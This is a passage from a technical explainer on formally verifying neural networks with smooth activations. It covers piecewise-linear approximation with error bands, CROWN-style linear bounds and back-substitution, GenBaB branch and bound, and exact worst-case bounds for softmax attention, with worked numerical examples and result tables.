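Applying g to its own output doubles the number of teeth, so s applications give a sawtooth $g_s$ with $2^{s-1}$ teeth. Now begin with the line x, which meets x² at 0 and 1 and lies 1/4 too high at the midpoint. Subtracting g(x)/4 bends the line down to the correct value at 1/2. The two resulting pieces are each 1/16 too high at their own midpoints, and subtracting $g_2(x)/16$ corrects both together. Because a square bends equally everywhere, all pieces need the same correction at each step, and one sawtooth provides it. After m steps the result is

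$$f_m(x) = x - \sum_{s=1}^{m} \frac{g_s(x)}{4^s},$$

which has $2^m$ pieces and an error of $4^{-(m+1)}$.

Each step adds a fixed number of neurons and divides the error by four, so the network's size grows in proportion to log(1/ε). *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) fits the whole computation, including a channel that carries x forward, into layers of at most five neurons. Ten steps give an error of about 0.0000002. Depth makes this slow growth possible. Yarotsky proved that with a single hidden layer, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as 1/√ε.

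An accurate imitation needs many pieces even when it uses few neurons. A line can stay within ε of the parabola y = x² over a width of at most √(8ε), so any piecewise linear imitation with that accuracy on [0, 1] has at least 1/√(8ε) pieces. The ten-step network uses about fifty neurons to produce 1,024 pieces, and therefore has at least 1,024 feasible patterns. The problem has a short description, but a verifier may still have to separate all those patterns.

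### Assembling softmax

Software usually computes softmax by first subtracting the largest score from every score, as *Mugi* (2026), a paper on hardware for language models, describes. The subtraction leaves the attention weights unchanged. Every exponential then lies between 0 and 1, and their sum S is at least 1, because the largest score contributes $e^0$. Multiplying each exponential by 1/S gives the weights. The piece counts follow from the integral formula and, for the product, from the identity above:

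| Step | Pieces for an error of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| Exponential of a score | about 22 |
| Sum of the exponentials | 1, since addition is exact |
| Reciprocal 1/S | about 32 |
| Exponential times reciprocal | about 16 for each of two squares |

Adding the exponentials introduces no new error, but their individual errors add up. They don't cancel, because a straight piece between two points of the exponential curve lies above the curve. With 1,000 tokens, errors of 0.001 in each exponential can raise the sum S by as much as 1, and a token that held nearly all the attention may then receive only about half. To keep the error of the sum at 0.001, each exponential must be accurate to one millionth, which takes about 700 pieces.

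The errors from approximating the reciprocal and the product reach each weight almost unchanged, since no exponential exceeds 1. If errors change each score by at most η, the absolute changes in the weights sum to at most 2η, however many tokens there are. *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026) uses this bound in its error analysis. Under this bound, the attention output changes by at most 2η times the largest entry among the values.

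### From an imitation to a proof

A property proved for an imitation may not hold for the original network. The two-neuron GELU network outputs 0 when $x_1 = x_2$. If we replace both GELUs with the nine-piece version, whose middle piece lies above the curve, the output never falls below 0.0179. We could therefore prove that the imitation's output is always at least 0.01, even though this is false for the original network.

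Adding an error band restores soundness. Let p be the nine-piece function, and replace GELU(z) with p(z) + e, where e can be any number between −0.01 and 0.01. The new network's possible behaviours then include the original's, so any property that holds for all of them holds for the original. In the two-neuron network, the output band is 0.02 on either side. The false claim no longer passes, because 0.0179 − 0.02 is negative. The true claim, that the output never exceeds 1 for inputs between 0 and 1, still passes, because the imitation stays below 0.70 and the original therefore stays below 0.72. The accuracy of p needs proving only once, and the rest of the argument uses only linear inequalities.

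The method is still sound but no longer complete, because a counterexample may exist only inside the band. The widths of the bands also add up across a layer. In the layer of 3,000 neurons with outgoing weights of 0.05, replacing GELU with a ReLU allowed an error of about 25. The nine-piece version reduces this to 1.5, and reducing it to 0.015 takes about a hundred pieces per neuron.

Further layers widen the band again. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, bound the growth with a Lipschitz constant Λ, the steepest slope of the activation function f. If the imitation receives ẑ instead of z, then

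$$|f(z) - p(\hat z)| \le |f(z) - f(\hat z)| + |f(\hat z) - p(\hat z)| \le \Lambda\,|z - \hat z| + e,$$

where e is now the largest error of p. For GELU, Λ is about 1.13. Suppose every neuron in the first layer has an error of at most 0.01, and a neuron in the second layer receives 100 of their outputs with weights of size 0.05. Its input can be off by 100 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05, and its output by 1.13 × 0.05 + 0.01, or about 0.066. With the same weights, the limit reaches about 0.39 in the third layer and 2.2 in the fourth.

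This calculation assumes that every error has the worst possible sign and falls on the steepest part of the curve. Schwartz and colleagues therefore use it only to decide where extra pieces help most. They fix a total number of pieces for the network and distribute them to minimize the weighted sum of the errors. For the proof, they keep each error as a separate variable in a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, the whole-number variables select the pieces. Because the errors are kept separate, the program can account for errors that cancel.

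### From sigmoid boxes to transformers

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella introduced an early version of this method in 2010 for networks with sigmoid activations. They cut the input axis into intervals of width p and enclosed the curve in a box over each one. Because the sigmoid always rises, its values at the two ends of an interval give the bottom and top of the box. If the solver found a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, they reduced p and tried again. Their test network predicted the position of a robot arm from six joint angles and had three hidden neurons (decomposition.al, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, 2016).

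Boxes did poorly in a later comparison. Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, trained 16 sigmoid networks, with 24 to 500 neurons, to advise a train when to brake. They gave the solver iSAT four questions about each network and four hours per question. It finished 26 of the 64 runs with boxes 0.5 wide, and 36 with a built-in rule that computes ranges for the sigmoid directly and so needs no pieces. Grundt and colleagues suspected that the many cases slowed the solver, but did not test this. The result is weaker evidence about sloping pieces, which fit the sigmoid more closely. Near zero, a box 0.5 wide is about 0.12 high, whereas a straight line across the same interval is within 0.003 of the sigmoid.

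*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) encloses a curve between bounds made of straight pieces. Where a function curves upward, lines between points on its graph bound it from above and tangents bound it from below; where it curves downward, the roles are reversed. OVERT chooses breakpoints that keep the area between each bound and the curve small, then moves both bounds slightly outward to allow for rounding. It shifts the factors of a product to make them positive and rewrites the product as the exponential of a sum of logarithms, so it only has to enclose functions of one variable. The curves it enclosed came from the physics of systems such as pendulums, while the networks that controlled those systems used ReLUs. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) continues this work with OvertPoly, which also encodes its bounds as mixed-integer programs.

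The method of Schwartz and colleagues covers GELU in principle. They tested it on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks with 20 to about 22,000 parameters. Each unit in these networks learns its own curve. Distributing the pieces by need gave narrower output ranges than giving every unit the same number, in roughly the same total time. The reported ranges are not strictly proven, because the implementation checked each curve at 1,000 points and left out the correction for its behaviour between them. They omitted this correction because it was negligible in the cases they examined by hand.

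Work on transformers has adopted parts of the approach. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses ReLUs to express bounds on the products in attention, then encloses those ReLUs between linear functions instead of checking every piece. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) replaces activations such as GELU with polynomials and verifies a limit on the error, which makes the replacement sound.

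*NanoZK* (2026) uses a fine approximation for a different purpose, to prove that a provider really ran GPT-2 on a given input. It stores GELU as a table of 2,048 points between −6 and 6. Straight lines between neighboring points would be within 0.000004 of the curve. But the proof covers one run of the model, and the claim that GELU's inputs stay inside the table's range is based on measurements. A proof about all admissible inputs would need a guaranteed range for GELU's inputs.

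### Transformers that imitate piecewise linear networks

Imitation also works in the other direction. Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, showed that transformers can imitate maxout networks, whose neurons each output the largest of several affine functions. ReLU networks are a special case. The construction uses attention to choose the maximum. If the scores are the numbers themselves, multiplied by a large factor λ, softmax puts nearly all the weight on the largest, and the weighted average is close to the maximum. For two numbers that differ by t, the average falls short by

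$$\frac{t}{1 + e^{\lambda t}},$$

which is never more than about 0.28/λ. Three transformer blocks can imitate one maxout layer in this way, to within any ε, with λ in proportion to 1/ε. The imitation is exact if hardmax, which gives all the weight to the largest score, replaces softmax.

In *Transformer Approximations from ReLUs*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for transformers made only of attention layers. They translate each ReLU layer into three attention layers, but their bound on the necessary λ grows exponentially with the depth of the ReLU network. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) replaces the ReLUs in a hand-built transformer with sharpened GELUs, without changing the size of any layer.

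Gu and colleagues conclude that the number of linear regions a transformer architecture can realize grows exponentially with its depth. They say an architecture realizes N regions if suitable weights bring it arbitrarily close to a piecewise linear function with N regions. They note that the transformers themselves are not piecewise linear, so the count does not describe regions inside a trained language model.

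The theorem also concerns weights chosen for the purpose, with a very large λ, and training need not produce similar ones. The general construction uses 93 blocks even for an arbitrary piecewise linear function with only two regions, defined on two tokens of one number each. A verifier has the reverse problem, because it starts with a given transformer and has to find a piecewise linear function that approximates it with few pieces and a proven error band. The theorem doesn't limit how many pieces that takes.

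## How do linear bounds and case splitting work on smooth activations?

Many of the most successful verifiers start by bounding a smooth activation with two straight lines, one above the curve and one below it. These bounds are much coarser than an approximation made of many straight pieces, but they hold over the whole range of inputs the neuron can receive, so the verifier doesn't have to work out which piece each neuron is on. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits a neuron's input range in two and computes tighter bounds for each part.

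### One line above and one below

A linear relaxation is a pair of linear functions that enclose a nonlinear operation from below and above on a given range. Suppose the pre-activation z of a GELU neuron lies between −1 and 1. GELU returns −0.159 at the left end and 0.841 at the right end, and the chord through these two points is 0.5z + 0.341. GELU bends upward on this range, so the chord bounds it from above and any tangent bounds it from below. The tangent at zero is 0.5z, which gives

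$$0.5z \;\le\; \mathrm{GELU}(z) \;\le\; 0.5z + 0.341 \qquad \text{for } -1 \le z \le 1.$$

The rest of the proof can use the two lines instead of the curve and let the neuron's output be any number between them. This is sound because the real output is one of those numbers. But the lines also allow wrong outputs, such as 0.341 at z = 0, where GELU returns 0.

A ReLU needs a relaxation on this range too. Its chord, 0.5z + 0.5, bounds it from above, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 bounds it from below. With α = 0.5 the two lines are 0.5 apart, so at this stage the ReLU's relaxation is looser than GELU's. But when a ReLU's pre-activation cannot change sign, the ReLU is affine and needs no relaxation. *Learning to Split* describes how verifiers use computed ranges to find such neurons and leave them out of the case analysis. A GELU neuron is never exactly affine, but its relaxation becomes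 tight far from zero. For inputs between 3 and 4, the two lines can be as little as 0.001 apart.

### Ranges with an inflection point

The chord is a lower bound and the tangent is an upper bound where a curve bends downward, and the reverse holds where it bends upward. Neither rule works if the range contains an inflection point, where the bend changes direction. The sigmoid has one at zero, and GELU has two, at ±√2.

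On the range from 0.5 to 3, for example, GELU first bends upward and then downward. Its chord is not an upper bound, because it passes about 0.02 below the curve near z = 2.1. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) handles this case for the sigmoid and similar functions with a line that starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it beyond the inflection point, which a binary search locates. For GELU on this range, the tangent point is near 2.1, and the line's slope is 1.073 instead of the chord's 1.060. If the tangent point falls outside the range, the chord is a valid upper bound. The lower line is found the same way, but it passes through the right end of the curve and is tangent to the part that bends upward.

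*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule for GELU. A range on one side of zero contains at most one inflection point, so the method above applies. If the range [l, u] includes zero, the upper line is the chord, even when both inflection points lie inside the range.

The chord is a safe upper bound because the gate Φ is increasing. For positive z, Φ(z) is at most Φ(u), so GELU(z) = zΦ(z) is at most zΦ(u), the line from the origin to the right end of the curve. For negative z, Φ(z) is at least Φ(l), and multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality, so GELU(z) is at most zΦ(l), the line from the left end to the origin. These two lines bend upward where they meet at the origin, so the chord lies above them. The same argument works for SiLU.

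The lower line is a tangent whose touching point can move between two limits, and a binary search also finds these limits. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* distinguishes more cases and gets noticeably closer lines than this rule gives at its starting values.

### Back-substitution

Linear bounds on single neurons are useful only if they lead to a bound on the network's output. CROWN, a method by Zhang and colleagues, computes this bound by working backward from the output to the input.

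In the two-neuron network with GELU, $h_1 = \mathrm{GELU}(d)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{GELU}(-d)$, where $d = x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1. Adding the upper lines gives

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; (0.5d + 0.341) + (-0.5d + 0.341) \approx 0.68.$$

The terms in d cancel, and 0.68 is the true maximum. This proves the earlier sections' claim that the output never exceeds 1, without splitting into cases. Bounding each neuron by a number instead of a line would give a limit of 1.68, which is too weak to prove the claim.

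Now change the output to $v = h_1 - h_2$. An upper bound on −h₂ requires a lower bound on h₂, because the minus sign reverses the inequality. This is the sign rule: to bound the output from above, use the upper line of every neuron with a positive coefficient and the lower line of every neuron with a negative one. For a lower bound, do the opposite. Here the rule gives

$$v \;\le\; (0.5d + 0.341) - (-0.5d) = x_1 - x_2 + 0.341.$$

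The last step is to maximize this linear function over the admissible inputs. If each input can move by at most ε from a centre $x_0$, the maximum of $c \cdot x + b$ is

$$c \cdot x_0 + b + \varepsilon \sum_j |c_j|,$$

because the worst input moves every coordinate in the direction of its coefficient's sign. With $x_0 = (0.5, 0.5)$ and ε = 0.5, the bound on v is 0 + 0.341 + 0.5 · 2 = 1.341. In fact v equals d for every input, so its true maximum is 1, and the looseness of the bound is 0.341.

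In a deeper network, CROWN repeats this step for each layer. It replaces the last hidden layer's activations with their bounding lines, substitutes the affine formulas for the pre-activations, and collects the coefficients. The result is linear in the previous layer's activations, so CROWN can apply the sign rule again with the new coefficients. It substitutes numbers for the inputs only at the end, so terms from different neurons can still cancel, as the terms in d did above.

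To draw the lines, CROWN needs the range of every pre-activation. It finds these ranges by treating each neuron in turn as the output, starting with the earliest layer. For m layers of n neurons, the total time is proportional to m²n³.

Zhang and colleagues used these bounds to certify how much an image can change without changing the network's answer. They searched for the largest ε at which the lower bound for the correct label still exceeds the upper bound for a chosen wrong one. CROWN handled a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, and smooth activations took only about 20 percent longer than ReLUs. On digit classifiers with three layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified change per pixel was about 18 percent smaller for the sigmoid network than for the ReLU network, and 54 percent smaller for the tanh network. The networks were trained separately,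 so some of the difference may come from their robustness rather than from looser bounds.

### Choosing the slopes

In the bound on v, the lower line for $h_2$ was the tangent at zero, which leaves the smallest area between the two lines. The tangent at −1 is −0.083z − 0.242. It is a worse description of the neuron, since at z = 0 it lies 0.242 below the curve. Yet with this line the bound becomes

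$$v \;\le\; (0.5d + 0.341) - (0.083d - 0.242) \approx 0.417d + 0.583,$$

which is at most 1, the exact maximum. The output is largest at d = 1, where the pre-activation of $h_2$ is −1, and that is where the new line touches the curve.

The best line for a single neuron is therefore not always the best for the network. In *Fastened CROWN*, Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) also found that closer lines can produce looser final bounds. To tighten the final bound, they used gradient descent to adjust the points where the lines touch the sigmoid and tanh curves. On a sigmoid network with 12 layers of 20 neurons, the average certified change rose from 0.078 to 0.151. On sigmoid networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the gains were 18 to 38 percent.

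Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, did the same for the slope α of a ReLU's lower line, and the method became known as α-CROWN. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the optimization can stop at any time. The resulting bound can be tighter than a linear program's, because the linear program finds the best bound for fixed ranges, while optimizing the slopes in early layers also narrows the ranges of later neurons.

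On a smooth curve, changing a line's slope also changes how high the line has to be. Developers used to derive a separate rule for each activation function. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, replaced these rules with a general one. For any slope m, the line mz + b is an upper bound on the activation f if

$$b = \max_{l \le z \le u}\big(f(z) - mz\big).$$

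The maximum occurs either at an end of the range or where the curve has slope m. For the sigmoid, a formula gives the points with that slope. For functions without such a formula, the method, SLiR, encloses the curve between piecewise linear functions once, before the optimization starts, and computes the maximum from them. These functions have straight pieces like those in the previous section, but the verifier never has to split on them. SLiR verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing methods, and it covers the standard activation functions in 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN.

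A formula specific to one activation function can make bounding very fast. In *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2025) calculate a tangent's height directly from its slope. On random sigmoid networks of different sizes and weight spreads, their method was 8 to 360 times faster than α-CROWN, and its bounds ranged from 15 percent better to 32 percent worse. Chevalier and colleagues attribute the worse results to their method's cruder starting pre-activation ranges, which α-CROWN improves as it runs.

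### Cutting a range in two

Some looseness remains whatever the slopes. Subtract d from the output v, as a direct connection from the input could do, and the result is

$$r = h_1 - h_2 - d,$$

which is zero for every input, with GELU and with ReLU. No pair of lines can prove this over the full range. Any line above GELU at both −1 and 1 is at least 0.341 high at z = 0, and any line below GELU is at most 0 there, so the bound on r cannot be less than 0.341. For the ReLU version it cannot be less than 0.5.

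We can now split the range at d = 0. In the ReLU version, $h_1 = d$ and $h_2 = 0$ when d is positive, and $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = -d$ when d is negative. r is exactly zero in both cases, so these two cases complete the proof.

For GELU between 0 and 1, the chord is 0.841z and the tangent parallel to it is 0.841z − 0.075. The lines are now 0.075 apart instead of 0.341, and the same is true between −1 and 0. The bound on r falls to 0.075 but not to zero. Further cuts continue the pattern:

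| Equal parts of [−1, 1] | Largest gap for ReLU | Largest gap for GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.341 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.006 |

Halving the width of each part cuts the gap to roughly a quarter, as the h²/8 rule for straight pieces predicts. Eight parts are enough to prove that r never exceeds 0.01. But GELU is not affine on any interval, so some gap always remains, and no amount of splitting can prove that r never exceeds 0.

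A ReLU changes its formula at zero, so the network determines where the verifier splits. Once the verifier has split every ReLU, there is nothing left to relax. With N ReLUs, this takes at most N splits along any branch of the case analysis. On a smooth activation, the verifier chooses where to split and can always split again, which tightens the bound but never makes it exact. This is enough to prove properties that hold with some margin, though smaller margins require more splits.

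Xu and colleagues proved that a verifier using only back-substitution can remain undecided even after splitting every ReLU. For example, if it splits the two neurons of the ReLU version separately, one case has both neurons on. The formula for r is then d − (−d) − d = d, and back-substitution gives a maximum of 1 over the box of inputs. Both neurons can be on only at d = 0, where r is 0, but back-substitution does not enforce that condition. A linear program does, so it finds the correct maximum of 0. Xu and colleagues therefore use a linear program only for the cases that the faster method leaves undecided, and they proved that the combination is complete.

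This alternation of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. The verifier can also split the inputs instead of the neurons. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, a verifier that builds on α-CROWN, cuts a box of inputs into smaller boxes and processes tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. Input splitting works as well for smooth functions as for ReLU, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits a control system with a few inputs better than a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072.

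For large inputs, verifiers usually split neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that these are typically piecewise linear neurons, though splitting has also worked on other activations.

### GenBaB

GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, can split the input of any nonlinear operation. It is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the international neural network verification competition in 2023 and 2024. GenBaB first tries to prove the property with optimized linear bounds alone. If that fails, it repeatedly takes an unsolved case, picks a neuron with range [l, u] and a point p inside that range, and splits the case into one with range [l, p] and one with range [p, u]. It adds each new constraint to the bound calculation as a penalty term with an adjustable weight. It stops when no unsolved cases are left or time runs out.

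For a ReLU, the split point p is always zero. For a smooth function, the middle of the range is often a poor choice. If a GELU neuron's input ranges from −1 to 5, the middle is 2, where the curve is already almost straight. Splitting there leaves a total area of about 1.72 between the upper and lower lines of the two parts, compared with about 0.58 for a split at zero.

GenBaB looks for the point that makes this area smallest. Searching during a proof would take too long, so it builds a lookup table beforehand. For functions of one input, the table stores the best point for pairs of lower and upper input bounds between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01. During the proof, GenBaB uses the entry for the closest pair. Building the table took 82 seconds for the GELU networks and about 12 minutes for the transformers, and the same table works for every image given to the same model.

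GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to cut. Computing the full bound after every possible cut would be too slow, so it estimates the bounds. During the first pass, it stores two linear functions of the network's input for each neuron, one a lower bound on the neuron's value and the other an upper bound. To score a cut, it recomputes the linear bounds only for the operations that take the neuron's value as input, and works out the resulting bound on the output in terms of the neuron. It then substitutes the stored functions for the neuron, which gives a bound in terms of the network's input without going through the layers in between. An older scoring rule, designed for ReLUs, goes back only one layer and ignores the remaining linear terms.

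Some operations in a transformer, such as multiplication, have two inputs. GenBaB can cut the range of either input, and its table for such operations uses a coarser step of 0.1. If one value feeds several nonlinear operations, the best cut minimizes the sum of their gaps.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 classifiers that they had trained to resist attacks. The task was to prove that changing every colour value by at most 1/255 of its full range cannot change the label. They removed images that plain CROWN could already verify and images on which an attack succeeded, kept up to 100 of the rest for each model, and allowed five minutes per image. The counts for the GELU networks, out of 100 images each, show the effect of each part of the design:

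| GELU network | No splitting | Cuts in the middle, older scoring | Cuts in the middle, new scoring | New scoring and lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 100 neurons | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| 4 layers of 200 neurons | 33 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| 4 layers of 500 neurons | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

Splitting helps on smooth functions, even though it never makes the linear bounds exact. But on the widest network, the new scoring and the lookup table did no better than the simplest form of splitting. The benefit also depends on how much the image can change. For the smallest network, splitting raised the count from 39 to 65 when the allowed change was 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 when it was 8/255.

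The same experiments included vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat the patches as tokens. These were small models with one or two layers, and their feed-forward layers used ReLUs. Shi and colleagues also ran a version that split only the ReLUs and left every other operation whole:

| Vision transformer | No splitting | Only ReLUs split | All operations split | Images in the test |
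|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from cutting the ReLUs, the only part of these transformers that has paths in the full sense. Also cutting the products, exponentials, divisions and square roots added one or two images per model. The lines around these operations may already be close enough for such small changes to an image, or each cut there may help too little to make a difference within five minutes. The counts don't show which explanation is right. In the smallest model, 18 of the 67 images remained undecided.

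The result is less encouraging for language models that use GELU or SwiGLU, because they have no ReLUs to split. Splitting the smooth activations in the GELU networks gave some of the same benefit, but those networks had no attention, and none of the transformers in the experiments used GELU.

### Refinement from counterexamples

GenBaB computes its cuts before it is given a particular problem. *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2018) develops a method that uses failed counterexamples to choose where to refine, for formulas with exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. The solver handles only linear constraints, so it starts by treating each curved function as unknown, apart from a few simple facts. It then searches for a violation of the property and checks any it finds against the real function.

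On a GELU neuron with z between −1 and 1, the procedure would work as follows. Suppose the solver proposes a violation in which z = 0.5 and the neuron's output h is 0.2. The true output is 0.346, so the violation is spurious. The proposed point lies below a curve that bends upward, and the tangent at 0.5 separates the two. The solver adds the constraint

$$h \ge 0.867z - 0.088$$

and searches again. Suppose it now proposes h = 0.5 at the same z, which is above the curve. No tangent can exclude this point, but two chords that meet at the curve can:

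$$h \le 0.336z + 0.178 \ \text{ if } z \le 0.5, \qquad h \le 0.991z - 0.150 \ \text{ if } z \ge 0.5.$$

Unlike the tangent, the chords introduce a case split at 0.5. Where a curve bends downward, the chords give the lower bound and the tangent gives the upper bound. The property is proved when no values that satisfy the constraints violate it.

The solver works with fractions, but functions such as the exponential usually have irrational values at fractions. Cimatti and colleagues therefore use Taylor polynomials with a proven error limit to place the true value between two fractions. They draw the tangents and chords from these polynomials so that the constraints remain sound. Their solver decided more problems than competing solvers on a collection from system verification and mathematics, but the comparison did not involve neural networks.

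*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses linear bounds and case splitting on networks with sigmoids. It starts with one pair of lines for each sigmoid and runs the solver Marabou. If Marabou returns a spurious counterexample, one that fits the lines but not the sigmoid itself, the method adds a bound made of two straight segments that meet on the curve at the counterexample's z. The paper proves that two segments are always enough to exclude the point. To limit the number of cases, the method adds at most 30 of these bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round.

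Shi and colleagues compared GenBaB with the published results of this refinement method on four sigmoid digit classifiers, using 100 images for each. GenBaB verified 71, 83, 62 and 92 images, and the refinement method verified 65, 75, 96 and 63. The figure of 96 cannot be right, because an attack showed that a sound method could verify at most 92 images for the third network. The refinement procedure has a soundness proof, so the error is presumably in the implementation or the evaluation.

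## What takes the place of a branch at softmax?

Softmax has no corner at which a verifier could split it. The verifiers described so far break it into exponentials, a sum and a division, and bound each of these between lines. The attention weights sum to one, so raising one score lowers all the other weights, but bounding the steps separately loses this connection. Two approaches keep softmax whole. Given a range for every score, a verifier can find the worst possible result exactly by comparing a short list of candidates. And if one score is far above the others, softmax puts nearly all the weight on a single token, so the attention layer behaves almost like a branch.

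### The worst case over score intervals

Consider one query that attends to K keys, and suppose a verifier has already proved a score interval $[\ell_j, u_j]$ for each of them. After back-substitution, the quantity it wants to bound is linear in the attention output, so each key contributes its attention weight times some number $c_j$ that depends on the key's value. If the values vary too, the verifier can use the lowest possible $c_j$, which is safe because attention weights are never negative. What remains is the problem

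$$\min_{\ell_j \le s_j \le u_j} F(s), \qquad F(s) = \sum_j c_j a_j = \frac{\sum_j c_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve this problem exactly. They begin by showing that the minimum lies at a corner of the box of scores, where every score is at one end of its interval. Write $y_j = e^{s_j}$, hold every score except $s_i$ fixed, and let D be the sum of the other $y_j$ and A the sum of the other $c_j y_j$. Then

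$$F = \frac{c_i y_i + A}{y_i + D}, \qquad \frac{dF}{dy_i} = \frac{c_i D - A}{(y_i + D)^2}.$$

The numerator of the derivative does not contain $y_i$, so F only rises, only falls, or stays constant over the interval. F is therefore at least as low at one end of the interval as at any point inside it. Starting from any minimizing point, we can move the scores one at a time to an end of their intervals without increasing F, until we reach a corner.

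There are $2^K$ corners, but sorting the coefficients leaves only K + 1 of them to check. Let ρ be the minimum we are looking for. Every admissible choice of scores has F ≥ ρ, and multiplying by the positive denominator gives

$$\sum_j (c_j - \rho)\,y_j \ge 0,$$

with equality where F is smallest. A point that minimizes F therefore also minimizes this sum, and the sum can be minimized one term at a time. If $c_j$ is below ρ, its term is smallest when the score is as high as possible. If $c_j$ is above ρ, the score should be as low as possible, and if the two are equal, the term is zero either way. We don't know ρ in advance, but we do know that the raised keys are the ones with the smallest coefficients. Once the coefficients are in increasing order, the only open question is where the raised keys stop, and there are K + 1 possible places. Running totals give the value of F at each of them,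 so sorting takes most of the time. With 1,000 keys, this means 1,001 candidates instead of about $10^{301}$ corners.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, gets the same candidates from the derivative with respect to a score,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(c_j - F).$$

Raising a score pulls the average toward that key's coefficient, so it lowers F exactly when the coefficient is below F.

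For example, take three keys whose scores all lie between −1 and 1, with c = (0, 1, 2). The four candidates are:

| Scores | Attention weights | F |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |
| 1, −1, −1 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |

The exact minimum is about 0.32. Bounding each weight alone gives a weaker result. A weight is smallest when its own score is at the bottom of its interval and all the others are at the top,

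$$a_j \ge \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne j} e^{u_l - \ell_j}},$$

which is about 0.063 for each key here. That proves only that F is at least 0.063 + 2 × 0.063, or 0.19. The second and third weights can't both be that small, because the first would then have to be 0.87, and its own upper limit is 0.79.

Requiring the weights to sum to one and stay within their limits raises the bound to 0.28, with weights of 0.787, 0.150 and 0.063. Softmax cannot produce these weights either, because the first is more than twelve times the third, and scores that differ by at most 2 allow a ratio of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4.

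A corner resembles an activation pattern, with "high" and "low" in place of "on" and "off". But a corner describes only the worst case. An ordinary input has scores inside the intervals, where softmax is no simpler than anywhere else.

No sound method that uses only the coefficients and the intervals can prove a lower bound above the exact minimum, because some scores in the box reach it. Proving a higher bound therefore requires information that the intervals don't contain, rather than a better formula for softmax.

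### Convex bounds on single weights

Before this exact solution, verifiers bounded each attention weight without using the coefficients. Early work on transformers used straight lines as bounds. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the lines with curves, a convex function below each weight and a concave function above it. With these bounds, an optimizer doesn't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

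Their tighter bounds start from the logarithm of a weight,

$$\log a_1 = s_1 - \log \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

The last term is the log-sum-exp function, which is convex. For the lower bound, they replace each exponential in the sum with its chord $h_j$ over the score interval. The chord lies above the curve, so

$$a_1 \ge \frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_j h_j(s_j)}.$$

They proved that this approach's upper bound is always at least as tight as the one from treating softmax as a sum of exponentials followed by a reciprocal, which is itself tighter than the older linear bound. For lower bounds, they proved the same ordering only for two keys and found some exceptions with more keys.

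In the three-key example, these curved lower bounds come within 0.0001 of the exact minimum. But CROWN and similar verifiers can propagate only linear functions, so for attention layers Wei and colleagues used planes tangent to the curves at the middle of the score box. Here, the tangent planes give a lower bound on F of only 0.16, which is worse than the 0.19 from bounding each weight by a constant.

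The planes still did much better than the older lines on some models. On a medium-sized attention network for MNIST digits, they raised the share of test images certified against changes of up to 5/256 per pixel from 30.0 to 71.6 percent. On a transformer that classified movie reviews, the gain was at most 2.2 percentage points. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi later compared their exact solution with the log-sum-exp bounds on random examples with 4 to 128 keys. The exact solution gave tighter lower bounds on average at every size and ran 3 to 24 times faster.

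### Certified rates on small models

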